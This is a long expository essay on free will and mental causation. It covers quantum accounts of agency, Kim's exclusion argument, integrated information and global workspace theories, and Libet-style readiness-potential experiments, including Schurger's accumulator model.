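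Adlam and colleagues require only the ability to choose reliably, not success every time, so people who often choose badly can still meet their conditions for agency. Simple animals may not meet them, since they may never compare imagined futures, but Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields use weaker notions of agency. A system could follow a fixed list of responses without copying anything, but in a complicated world the list would become impossibly long. Their argument is strongest against theories that put deliberation itself in a coherent quantum state.

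Orch OR may be such a theory, though it gives no explicit account of deliberation. If its quantum computer has no information about which set of states encodes its data, it cannot copy its world-model. If it has that information and uses only those states, it can deliberate, but a classical system could do the same. Hameroff and Penrose could say that deliberation is classical and only consciousness is quantum. They would then have to explain how people consciously experience their own deliberation, and how a non-computable collapse passes information to memory.

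D'Ariano and Faggin face a similar difficulty. They explain the privacy of experience by saying that nobody can copy it, but people remember their experiences and use them in decisions. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that the brain prepares the same state many times and measures the copies to form an approximate memory. Adlam and colleagues reply that the brain could not produce those copies from a single unknown state without violating the no-cloning theorem.

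Kane is in a better position, because he does not say that agents are purely quantum. A businesswoman could use classical information to compare her options, and quantum chance could enter only when she chooses. But Kane wants indeterminism throughout her effort to decide. Adlam and colleagues ask how she could think of a third option, which requires a new world-model, if she were already in a superposition of intending to help and intending to walk on. Kane can avoid this problem by relying on many small random events that decohere immediately and slightly change the activity of her neurons. She would then never be in such a superposition, and her deliberation would be an ordinary, noisy brain process.

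## Whether conscious states cause actions

If a businesswoman's deliberation is an ordinary, noisy brain process, her neurons alone may cause her actions. Suppose certain cells fire and make her stop to help someone, while her conscious wish to help merely accompanies the firing. Nothing she thought or felt would have affected what she did, so she would lack agency even if determinism were false and chance had left her future open. Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, calls this the "challenge from epiphenomenalism".

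The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the problem of mental causation used to be how an immaterial mind could move a body. Most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial minds, but a version of the problem remains. If a decision is a state of the brain, it has physical properties, such as involving particular cells, and mental properties, such as being a decision to help. The physical properties seem enough to move the body, so it is unclear what the mental ones contribute.

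### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument against non-reductive physicalism, the popular view that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical to them. The usual reason for denying identity is that many different neural states can realise the same intention. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out Kim's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows for a woman who picks up a cup:

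1. Her intention supervenes on the state of her neurons but is not identical to it.
2. Suppose the intention causes her arm to move.
3. The physical world is causally closed, so some physical state was sufficient to move her arm. This was presumably the neural state on which the intention supervenes.
4. If a state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on that state also causes the effect.
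5. So the intention did not cause her arm to move, which contradicts step 2.

Step 4 is the *exclusion principle*. It is appealing because it would be strange if every human action had two complete causes, the way a man's death does when two gunmen happen to shoot him at the same instant, each with a fatal bullet. A critic can answer that no coincidence is involved, because an intention and the neurons that realise it are not independent in the way two gunmen are.

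List and Menzies discuss only deterministic causes, but chance would not help the woman's intention cause her movement. Suppose the state of her neurons gives the movement a probability of 0.7. If physical causes fix that probability, as closure requires, her intention cannot raise or lower it.

List and Menzies (2017) argue in *My brain made me do it* that the same reasoning lies behind many claims that neuroscience threatens free will. Someone who says "my brain made me do it" assumes that if the brain caused an action, the person did not.

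### Consciousness as a by-product

Someone who accepts Kim's reasoning but still thinks that mental states are distinct from physical ones may end up with *epiphenomenalism*, the view that brain events produce mental events, which have no effects on the physical world. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which does nothing to move the train. On this view, when a man burns his hand, signals in his nerves, rather than the pain, make him pull it away.

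If epiphenomenalism is true, conscious states have no physical effects, so a man's pain does not make him say "that hurts." Daniel Dennett argued that the view is absurd because it implies that people's experiences never cause them to talk about those experiences. William James objected that consciousness would not have evolved unless it did something useful. James's objection is weaker. Frank Jackson pointed out that polar bears evolved thick coats for warmth, and that the coats' weight is a side effect that does not help the bears. Consciousness might likewise be a side effect of useful brain processes.

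Kim's argument applies to all mental states, conscious or not. An intention could cause an action because of the information it carries, even if the way it feels made no contribution. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, describes the hypothesis of *illusory conscious will*, that a person's conscious intention does not help cause her action. Identifying conscious experience with brain activity does not settle whether this is true, because that activity might be a by-product of the process that causes the action. Researchers investigate the question with experiments on the timing of brain activity.

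### What makes the difference

List and Menzies attack step 4. They think that a cause must make a difference to its effect, and that a sufficient condition often fails to do so. On their account, *F* makes a difference to *G* if two things are true:

- In every relevantly similar situation with *F*, *G* occurs.
- In every relevantly similar situation without *F*, *G* does not occur.

In an example of Stephen Yablo's, a pigeon has learned to peck at red objects and nothing else. It pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the target's being red made the difference. To make the difference, a cause must be such that the effect occurs if the cause is present, which rules out causes that are too general, and doesn't occur if the cause is absent, which rules out causes that are too specific. Similarly,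 if patients recover on any dose of at least 150 milligrams, a patient who took exactly 150 recovered because he took at least that much.

James Woodward applied this idea to research on intentions. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, hoping to build prosthetic devices for paralysed people, recorded neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains. A computer program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

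Many different sequences of spikes can produce the same average firing rate. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for fruit on its left, and one particular sequence realises this intention. If the spikes had come in a slightly different order but at the same rate, the monkey would still have had the intention and reached left. If it had intended to reach right, it would have done so. Its intention therefore makes a difference to its movement, but the exact sequence of spikes does not.

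List and Menzies restate Kim's principle as the claim that an effect cannot have difference-making causes at two levels at once. This is true in the monkey's case, but the principle works in reverse there, because the intention excludes the spikes as a difference-making cause. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, and it does not always happen. If the slightest change in the spikes would have stopped the monkey from reaching, both the intention and the spikes would have made a difference, and even the restated principle would be false. Whether neurons exclude intentions is therefore partly a question for experiment.

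In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger doubts that the exclusion principle fails for difference-making and develops an alternative account from Yablo's earlier work. A more basic objection is that List and Menzies have shown only which facts are useful in an explanation. The fact that crimson is a kind of red adds nothing to the light that enters the pigeon's eye from the crimson surface. Similarly, neural spikes make the monkey's muscles contract, and its intention adds no spikes. If causing something means producing it, the neurons alone seem to cause the monkey's movement.

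Experiments cannot easily answer this objection. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that nobody can change something that supervenes on neurons without changing the neurons. An electroencephalogram, for example, records the combined activity of many cells, so its waves cannot change unless the activity of some cells does. Likewise, an experiment that changed the monkey's intention would also change its neurons.

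Defenders of difference-making can ask what the extra "power" is. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the exclusion argument does not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. Doctors also show that a drug works by comparing what happens with and without it, and people accept that as showing causation, not just as a useful explanation. In this everyday sense, the monkey's intention causes its movement. That is probably enough for a compatibilist, but not for a libertarian who wants the agent to add something that physics leaves out.

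Predicting a monkey's movements from its neurons' firing rates does not show that *consciousness* causes anything. Firing rates are physical properties, and they fit the movement as well as the intention does. If a monkey had the same firing rates but no experience, the program would have predicted its movements just as well. We need a theory of what experience is to find out what it contributes.

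### Only what exists can cause

Integrated information theory gives consciousness the largest causal role. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) start from experience, the only thing whose existence they regard as beyond doubt. Every experience exists for the person who has it and is specific, unified, definite and structured. They look for a physical system whose causal powers have the same features.

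Tononi and colleagues say that something exists physically only if it can both affect things and be affected. They measure how unified a system is by working out how much of its power over its own states would disappear if it were cut at its weakest point. This amount is the system's *integrated information*, φ. Where several possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ exists in its own right, and they call it a *complex*. In their theory, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a complex. They think the main complex in people lies mostly towards the back of the cerebral cortex.

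If the complex exists in its own right, the neurons that make it up do not also exist in their own right, because that would count the same causal powers twice. Since only what exists can be a cause, the conscious person causes her decision and her neurons do not. Tononi and colleagues start with the mind and so reverse the argument of Kim, who assumes that the neurons are real causes and concludes that the mind has nothing left to cause.

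Free will also requires the person to be conscious of alternatives, weigh reasons, make a decision and carry it out. A woman driving on an empty highway, absorbed in music on the radio, is conscious and in control of the car but is not exercising free will. She begins to exercise it when she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack. Tononi and colleagues call this a "fork in the mind", and it does not require more than one physically possible future.

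They accept that a fast computer with a detailed model of her neurons might predict her turn before she made it, but they argue that predicting the turn is not the same as causing it. If someone sets off two identical rows of dominoes together, a falling domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the one in its own row. They think some indeterminism is necessary in the long run, because otherwise nothing in history could have gone differently, but they don't think it is what makes her present choice free.

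Tononi and colleagues argue that a conventional computer would not cause its choices, whatever it computed. They compare a system of four logic gates with a computer of 117 gates that simulates it perfectly. The four gates form a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero because it divides without loss into smaller parts, such as its clock and memory registers. It therefore does not exist in its own right, and making it larger would not change this. A perfect simulation of a human brain would talk like the person but would not decide anything or be responsible for anything. Their argument does not cover quantum computers or machines built to copy the brain's physical organization.

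The theory adds a rule about what exists and redescribes a physically closed system accordingly, but it adds no new law of motion. The rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs are still enough to predict what the woman does. Sanfey objects that a large structure cannot have more causal power than its microscopic parts without a new law or principle. Tononi and colleagues can reply that the parts do not exist separately and so have no causal power of their own to compare with the structure's.

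This reply depends entirely on the rule that only what exists for itself can cause. A rock that rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car does not exist for itself, and neither does the car, so the rock is not a cause in the full sense. Tononi and colleagues accept this and call the rock an "extrinsic" cause. But if extrinsic causes can crush a car, it is hard to see why those in the brain could not move an arm.

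Their evidence supports a link between integration and consciousness. The cerebellum has far more neurons than the cortex but is less integrated, and damage to it has little direct effect on consciousness. Causal interactions within the cortex also break down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These findings would be just as likely if neurons were causes in the full sense, so they don't help show that neurons are not.

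### Broadcasting and flexible control

Consciousness has a more modest role in global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars compared the mind to a theatre. Sanfey explains that the audience is the brain's many unconscious processes, and attention is a spotlight on the stage. Whatever the spotlight falls on becomes available to the whole audience, which can then help to deal with it. In Stanislas Dehaene's neuronal version, this happens when activity suddenly spreads through a large network in the prefrontal and parietal regions, an event known as *ignition*.

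Broadcasting makes flexible control possible. The woman on the highway can stay in her lane with little conscious thought, because practised routines link what she sees to how she steers. If she notices a sign for a bridge closure ahead, no single routine is enough. Once the information is in the workspace, she can remember another road, estimate how late she will be and phone her friend, even if she has never combined these steps before.

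The theory adds no new physical law either, since the workspace is a network of neurons and other neurons respond to its signals in the usual way. On this account, consciousness affects action if being conscious of the sign *is* having the information in the workspace. If the experience only accompanies the broadcast, the broadcast causes the action and the experience may still be an epiphenomenon. Global workspace theorists do not claim to explain why broadcasting should feel like anything.

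The two theories differ about machines. In Baars's original model, which was computational, control depends on how information flows, so a conventional computer with the right kind of workspace could have the same flexible control as the driver. Tononi and colleagues would deny that the computer controlled anything.

### A second law for the agent

Ohmura and colleagues think that an agent needs a law of its own. They first write epiphenomenalism as a pair of equations. Let *x* be the state of the neurons, *v* other physical quantities, and *X* the higher-level state that supervenes on *x*:

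(*x*ₜ₊₁, *v*ₜ₊₁) = *p*(*x*ₜ, *v*ₜ), and *X*ₜ = *b*(*x*ₜ).

Kim's problem, in mathematical form, is that the law *p* gives the next physical state without using *X*. Adding *X* to the law would not help, because one could replace it with *b*(*x*) and get a law about physical quantities again.

They solve this by adding something that does not supervene on *x*. In their model, the higher level contains several functions, such as *X* and *Y*, which depend on the strengths of neural connections. A string of symbols, *c*, specifies an equation that these functions should satisfy. If they don't, the mismatch is an error signal, and feedback adjusts the connections to reduce it.

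In a simple case, *X* multiplies a number by 2, *Y* adds 3, and *c* requires that the order not matter, so that *XY* = *YX*. Starting with 1, adding and then multiplying gives 8, while multiplying and then adding gives 5. Feedback could remove this error of 3 by reducing the number that *Y* adds to zero, and the system would then be at rest. If *c* changes to require that applying *X* twice have the same effect as applying it once, there is a new error, since the results are 4 and 2, and the system starts to adjust itself again.

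The symbols change according to a separate law, *P*:

(*c*ₜ₊₁, *w*ₜ₊₁) = *P*(*c*ₜ, *w*ₜ),

where *w* stands for other quantities that affect the symbols. (The two laws may run on different timescales.) Ohmura and colleagues identify *P* with the "I" that initiates action. A change in *c* corresponds to a new desire or belief, and feedback carries its effects down to the neurons. The agent follows laws, so its acts are not a matter of luck, but the law for *x* alone does not determine them.

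The model therefore contains a new law, but probably not a new law of physics. Ohmura and colleagues say that one could build such a system without violating physical laws or causal closure. If so, something physical has to store the symbols. A heating system with a programmable timer is similar. The timer's schedule supervenes on the state of the timer's circuits, not on the temperature of the boiler, and changing the schedule changes what the boiler does. One physical description could still cover both timer and boiler.

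The same is true of the agent. If *x* includes the neurons or circuits that store *c*, the whole system again follows a single physical law, and Kim can repeat his argument. If nothing physical stores *c*, closure fails. The model usefully describes how a system can change its own goals, but it avoids the exclusion argument only by leaving part of the physical system out of the base. It also does not explain why a system that follows *P* would be conscious.

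### Six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure openly accepts determinism and adds no law. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, regards free will as a form of control that evolved because animals had to deal with other agents, whose intentions they could not see. He breaks it down into six capacities, which come in degrees:

| Capacity | What it allows an agent to do | What happens without it |
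|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Simulate possibilities apart from its present surroundings | It only reacts to stimuli |
| Endogenous drive | Form goals from its own need to survive | Its goals have no basis in its own needs |
| Leeway | Generate alternatives from its own model and history | It has only one option |
| Normative self-governance | Infer social norms and restrain impulses that violate them | It acts on its drives without evaluating them, like Frankfurt's wanton |
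| Diachronic integrity | Keep to plans and commitments over time | Each distraction can end its plans |
| Experiential ownership | Recognise which actions and outcomes are its own | It acts but cannot attribute its actions to itself |

Verschure thinks consciousness lets a person review what she did and adjust how she will act in future, but does not trigger movements. A woman may snap at a colleague before she has thought about it, but if she later sees that she was unfair, she may hold back the next time. On this view, conscious evaluation affects behaviour even if it always comes too late to start the movement it evaluates. However, Verschure sets aside the question of what experience is like, so he leaves open whether the feeling of regret does anything that an unconscious review could not.

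Like List and Menzies, he relies on difference-making. He says the "difference-making cause" of an action is the agent's learning history, not its microphysical origins. He uses this against Pereboom's stories about Professor Plum, arguing that a manipulator could not simply write values into a passive brain, because what people learn depends partly on their own state and history. This may be a good objection to the cases where neuroscientists or his community shape Plum, but it does not affect Case 4, where nobody manipulates him.

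Verschure also applies the six capacities to current AI systems and concludes that none comes close to responsible autonomy. People supply the systems' goals, and the randomness in their outputs is luck rather than leeway. He therefore holds people responsible for the harm these systems do. Unlike Tononi and colleagues, he thinks engineers could in principle build a machine with all six capacities, and he proposes to test for them. He hypothesizes that all six are necessary, and a companion paper is meant to test this by removing or disturbing each capacity in turn.

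Leeway, the ability to do otherwise, is the capacity that matters most to the dispute about determinism. In Verschure's model, the agent generates alternatives by a deterministic process, evaluates them, and selects one based on its history. He concludes that the agent could have done otherwise. But an agent can consider an option that is not open to it. In van Inwagen's example, a person in a room with two doors, one of them locked, can consider leaving by the locked door.

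## What brain activity before a decision shows

A conscious decision can hardly start a movement if the brain has already begun to produce it. In 1965, the neurologists Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that the electrical signal from the scalp slowly becomes more negative for about a second before people move on their own initiative. They called this shift the *readiness potential*. John Eccles, who later proposed a quantum trigger at the synapse, thought people must become conscious of their intention before the readiness potential begins. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet set out to test this prediction, as Lavazza (2016) recounts in *Free Will and Neuroscience*.

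### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) describe the test in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*. A student watched a spot of light move around a screen like the second hand of a clock, but with each turn taking 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, she could flex the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. Libet and colleagues told her to let the urge come by itself and not to plan when to move. A few seconds after each movement, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

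Libet and colleagues recorded the readiness potential with electrodes on each student's scalp, and used electrodes on the forearm to detect when the muscle became active. The potential is only a few microvolts and hard to make out in a single movement, so they lined up the recordings of 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. Five students gave usable results.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active (milliseconds) |
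|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planned movements | 1,025 |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series of spontaneous movements | 535 |
| Student is aware of wanting to move | 204 |
| Student is aware of moving | 86 |

In the 20 spontaneous series behind the figure of 535 milliseconds, the potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. In five other spontaneous series it began later, and the gap was only 87 milliseconds, although a different way of measuring the onset raised this to 334. To check how accurately the students could use the clock, Libet and colleagues gave them weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students reported these pulses 47 milliseconds too early. If they also reported their intentions that much too early, they became aware of them about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which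 makes the gap between the potential and the intention slightly longer.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act. Libet (1999) later explained that, on the traditional view of free will, conscious will should appear before the readiness potential or at its onset, and command the brain to act.

Yet Libet did not reject free will. He thought that a student who becomes aware of her intention 150 milliseconds before she moves can still cancel the movement until the last 50 milliseconds or so, when it is too late to stop the signal to the muscle. Conscious will could therefore veto an act it had not started. Some students did mention urges they had not acted on. But Lavazza points out that brain activity also precedes a decision to cancel, so if earlier brain activity means that the urge is not free, the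 veto is not free either.

### When an intention begins

The students' reports are the weakest part of the experiment. The students timed their movements at 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which surprised Libet and colleagues.

Later events can also change when people think they formed an intention. Lavazza describes an experiment in which people pressed a button and heard a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds later. The later the tone came, the later they thought they had formed the intention to press. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to the brain 200 milliseconds after a movement made people report an earlier intention. People also sometimes believed they had decided to press a button when their reaction times showed that they had failed to stop themselves. People seem to work out when they formed an intention partly from what happens afterwards.

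Intentions may also start well before people can report them. *Volition and the Brain* (Frith and Haggard, 2018) discusses a study without a clock, in which people moved whenever they liked but had to cancel the movement if they were already thinking about it when they heard a tone. The timing of the tones that failed to prevent a movement suggested that people began to think about moving about 1.4 seconds before they moved. That is still slightly after the readiness potential usually begins, but it removes most of Libet's gap.

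Before moving, a person may go through several stages, from a vague inclination to a definite urge. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, reports that different ways of measuring when a decision occurs give very different times, and suggests that each captures a different stage. In a 1999 experiment by Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer, people chose whether to move their left or right index finger. The readiness potential tended to start later when people became aware of the urge earlier, the opposite of what would be expected if it caused their awareness. A difference in activity between the two sides of the brain, which indicates which hand is about to move, did start earlier when awareness was earlier. People may therefore feel the urge only once the brain has selected a particular movement.

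In 2021, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese published a meta-analysis of experiments like Libet's. It confirmed the order of events Libet had reported, but only a few small studies had measured the gap between the readiness potential and the intention, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

### Predicting a choice

If the brain settles what a person will do before she is aware of it, scientists should be able to predict her choice from her brain activity. The neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his group came closest in 2011, when they recorded 1,019 single neurons in 12 patients who performed Libet's task with electrodes in their brains. Many of these neurons began changing their firing rates about 1.5 seconds before the reported decision, especially in the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps prepare movements. Using 256 neurons from this area,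 the group could predict with over 80 percent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported decision, that a decision was coming.

The computer had to distinguish brain activity shortly before a decision from activity well before it. Its accuracy of 80 percent is much better than guessing, but every recording in the analysis ended in a movement, so the result does not show how often the same pattern occurs when no movement follows.

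In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues tried to predict which hand people would use to press a button. People in a brain scanner pressed with the left or right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers trained a computer program to associate patterns of brain activity with each hand, then used it to predict new choices. The program could use activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex to predict the choice several seconds before people said they had decided, but it was right only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, describe this as slightly above chance. By Georgiev's measure of unpredictability, 60 percent accuracy reduces the uncertainty about an even choice from 1 bit to about 0.97.

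An accuracy of 60 percent does not support Lavazza's description of such findings, in which an unconscious process has already "decided" what the person will do. The early activity might be a slight leaning towards one hand that the person often overcomes. Habit can make choices at least as predictable. The players in the BIG Bell Test switched between 0 and 1 about 64 percent of the time, so anyone who always bet on a switch would have beaten the brain scanner's accuracy without any brain data. Soon's program may not have relied on such habits, but the comparison shows that a modest success rate implies little.

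### Cancelling a movement

Libet's veto requires that people can still stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun. Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a game in which players earned points if they pressed a button before a stop light came on. A computer trained to recognise each player's readiness potential turned on the light when it detected one. Players could still cancel their movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If it came on later, they began to move anyway.

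The start of the readiness potential therefore does not commit anyone to moving. People may still have time for Libet's veto, even though they become aware of their intention at about the 200-millisecond limit or later. The players needed time to see the light and react to it, so someone who changes her mind without a signal might be able to stop after that limit. However, the game does not show that a *conscious* decision stopped the movement, since players may have reacted to the light automatically.

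### A ramp without a decision

If people can still cancel the movement, it is unclear what the readiness potential is. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argue that it may be largely a product of averaging.

A coin game shows how this could happen. A woman starts with a score of 0, adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, and presses a button as soon as the score reaches 3. Just before every press the score is 2, and one toss earlier it is 1. An experimenter who averaged the scores leading up to the press over many games would see a steady climb towards 3, and might conclude that the woman had started preparing several tosses earlier. But nothing before the last toss committed her to pressing then, since the score had often reached 2 and fallen back.

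Schurger and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in Libet's task. Each student knows that she should move at some point but has no reason to choose one moment over another. Her brain therefore moves close to the threshold for action and waits for random fluctuations to carry it across. In their model, the activity *x* changes in each short time step Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

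Here *I* is a weak, constant drive to move, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a random number, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The movement begins when *x* crosses a threshold.

The values that fitted the data best were *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, with a threshold of 0.298 and *c* fixed at 0.1. Without noise, the activity would rise until the leak balanced the drive at *I*/*k* = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the student would never move. The noise makes the activity vary around this level with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation away, so a fluctuation will eventually reach it. The leak takes about 1/*k* = 2 seconds to remove most of a fluctuation, so if the activity is at the threshold now, it was probably already higher than usual a second ago. Averaging the activity leading up to many crossings therefore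 gives a slow ramp.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people and chose the values of *I*, *k* and the threshold to match how long people waited before they moved. With those values, the model also very closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the movement. This is a good test of the model because the values were not chosen to fit the potential.

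Schurger and colleagues also predicted that if the activity fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a person is not about to move, and the person should then react faster to an unexpected signal. In a second experiment, a click sometimes interrupted people while they waited, and they had to press the button at once. The brain signal was more negative before the fastest third of these responses than before the slowest third, and the difference began before the click. People could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, and the researchers excluded the 4 percent of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

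On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported that they felt the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before the press. If so, Libet's gap disappears, because he mistook the start of a fluctuation for the start of a decision.

### Objections to the model

Schurger and colleagues admit that their results show only that the readiness potential *could* reflect random fluctuations. Their model also treats every movement as independent of the last, but people who had waited a long time before one movement tended to wait longer before the next. Nor does it account for people's slight preference for moving when the dot was in the lower half of the clock.

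The noise in the 2012 equation is also too simple. The random numbers in successive steps are independent, whereas real neural noise has slow trends. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) therefore tried a version with slowly varying noise.

*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) raises a more serious difficulty. People waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead whenever they liked, and in others only when told to. Before each skip, brain signals varied less from trial to trial, and the drop was larger when people chose the moment themselves. The model could reproduce the effect only with the extra assumption that noise decreases before a self-initiated action. This suggests that the brain prepares such actions in a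 consistent way and does not just wait for a random fluctuation.

In this model, movement depends on a constant drive as well as on noise. With the best-fitting values, the drive alone brings the activity almost three quarters of the way to the threshold. The drive comes from the person's agreement to take part and explains why she moves at all, while the noise mainly explains why she moves at one moment and not half a second later. It is therefore also misleading to say that the noise makes the decision. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) discusses what the fluctuations contribute.

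Wittmann and colleagues go further and call the readiness potential an artefact of averaging. They report that the signal becomes more negative before only about two thirds of single movements, and more positive before the rest. This makes it hard to see the potential as the cause of each movement, but other brain activity could still be hiding a small, regular preparation in some trials. According to *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, researchers still dispute what the potential reflects. The study concludes that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

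### Choices that matter

Few people care exactly when they flex a wrist. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared pointless choices with important ones by having people press one of two buttons to choose between two charities. In the important trials, the chosen charity could receive 1,000 dollars. In the pointless trials, both charities would get 500 dollars whichever button people pressed. Wittmann and colleagues report that a clear readiness potential appeared before the pointless choices but not before the important ones.

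If this is right, Libet's findings may not apply to the decisions for which we praise and blame people. But the evidence is mixed, since other researchers have found a larger readiness potential before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Even if the readiness potential is absent before a choice between charities, some other brain activity must precede that choice, unless the choice comes from outside the brain.

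Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for such activity in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, published in *Imaging Neuroscience*. They asked 49 adults to collect colourful balloons for a party. In free trials, a balloon had two colours, and people chose the one they wanted. In forced trials, it had only one, and they had to take it. They pressed a key with the right hand as soon as they had decided, then reported the colour. Because they always used the same finger, differences between the signals could not come from choosing a hand.

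Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced choices 0.86 seconds. Before both kinds of choice, a positive signal over the back of the head rose to about the same level whether the decision was fast or slow, but it rose more steeply for fast decisions. Researchers had already found this pattern when people judge what they see, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, and it is what one would expect if the brain gathers evidence until it has enough. Fong and colleagues found no reliable difference between free and forced choices in any of their three signals just before the key press. The readiness potential, which they measured over the left side of the brain, behaved more like a late stage in preparing the hand than a gradual weighing of evidence.

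News outlets reported the study in November 2026, and Scientific American published the researchers' own account. The Greek site ENIKOS claimed in the headline of *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* (2026) that the research overturned everything we knew about free will. The article retells an example in which a woman in a bakery queue decides on a doughnut, finds that only tarts are left, and buys a tart. The two decisions may well build up in the brain in similar ways, but the first depends on her preferences and the second on what the shop has left, as ENIKOS acknowledges. The study shows that the same process may lead to both kinds of choice, but it does not show that she was forced to choose the doughnut.

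The similarity may also be less complete than it looks. People in the free trials also had to recognise colours, so the tasks overlapped, and scalp electrodes would miss many differences between groups of neurons. Fong and colleagues did not ask when people became aware of their decisions, so their results don't show whether awareness came too late.

### What is left for conscious intention

These experiments are most damaging to the idea that a conscious act of will, with no earlier cause in the brain, starts each voluntary movement. Eccles's prediction failed, at least for the intentions people can report. Ginet's uncaused volitions also look less likely if neurons signal an approaching decision 700 milliseconds in advance. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, a 2012 review, adds that electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex can make a person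 feel an urge to move a particular part of the body, and that stronger stimulation makes that part move. Ginet could correctly answer that feeling an urge is different from deciding to act on it, but Libet's students were also reporting urges.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further, using Libet's results to argue that the experience of causing our actions is an illusion the mind constructs afterwards, as *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020) explains. The timing in Libet's data does not support this, because people were aware of their intention about 200 milliseconds before they moved, early enough for it to be a cause. Compatibilists expect intentions to have earlier causes, and such an intention can still cause a movement, just as a domino in the middle of a row is knocked over and then knocks over the next one. Frith and Haggard also note that Libet's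 conclusion may not surprise a neuroscientist who already thinks conscious experience is a consequence of brain activity.

But timing does not show that the intention was a cause either. The intention may accompany the brain activity that produces the movement without contributing to the movement, as epiphenomenalists think. Lavazza describes patients with parietal cortex damage who became aware of their decision to move only at about the time they began moving. They still moved when they wanted to, so a simple movement may not require awareness of the decision in the final moments before it.

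Conscious thought could matter earlier, when a person plans to act. Libet's students listened to instructions, agreed to move, and understood that they should wait for the spot to go round once. Otherwise they would not have flexed their wrists. Schurger and colleagues describe someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. A random fluctuation may determine when she picks it up, but she put it there because she wanted to drink it. Experiments on the last second before a movement cannot show whether this kind of conscious planning causes later actions.

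Libertarians can also say that scientists have tested the wrong decisions. In Feltz, Missal and Sims's book, the philosopher László Bernáth argues that such experiments may count against libertarians who treat all decisions alike, but not against those who think only a few special decisions are free. Kane, for example, requires freedom only in some difficult conflicts. But this also means the experiments don't support his theory.

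### Why the experiments do not test determinism

Soon's program may have predicted the wrong hand because the choice was undetermined, or because the choice depended on details that the scanner could not detect. A scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, so it would miss most of the relevant details even in a deterministic brain. A success rate of 60 percent is therefore compatible with either determinism or indeterminism.

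Even perfect prediction of decisions from brain activity would not prove determinism. Suppose a program could always tell, two seconds in advance, which hand a man would use. A quantum event three seconds before the movement might have decided it, in which case his choice was open until that event and fixed by the time the program made its prediction. Determinism holds that the whole history of the world is fixed, and an experiment on a few seconds of brain activity cannot show that.

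Tretter, Löffler-Stastka and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"*, argue that we can accept all the scientific evidence about the brain without assuming determinism. That is correct, but the evidence is equally compatible with determinism.

The noise in Schurger's model is not evidence against determinism. "Noise" here means fluctuations that are unrelated to the task and that the model does not explain. They could come from quantum events, heat, or thousands of other neurons that follow strict laws. Schurger and colleagues ran their simulations in MATLAB, which normally generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure. Starting it with the same settings produces the same numbers, so the simulated student moves at exactly the same moment.
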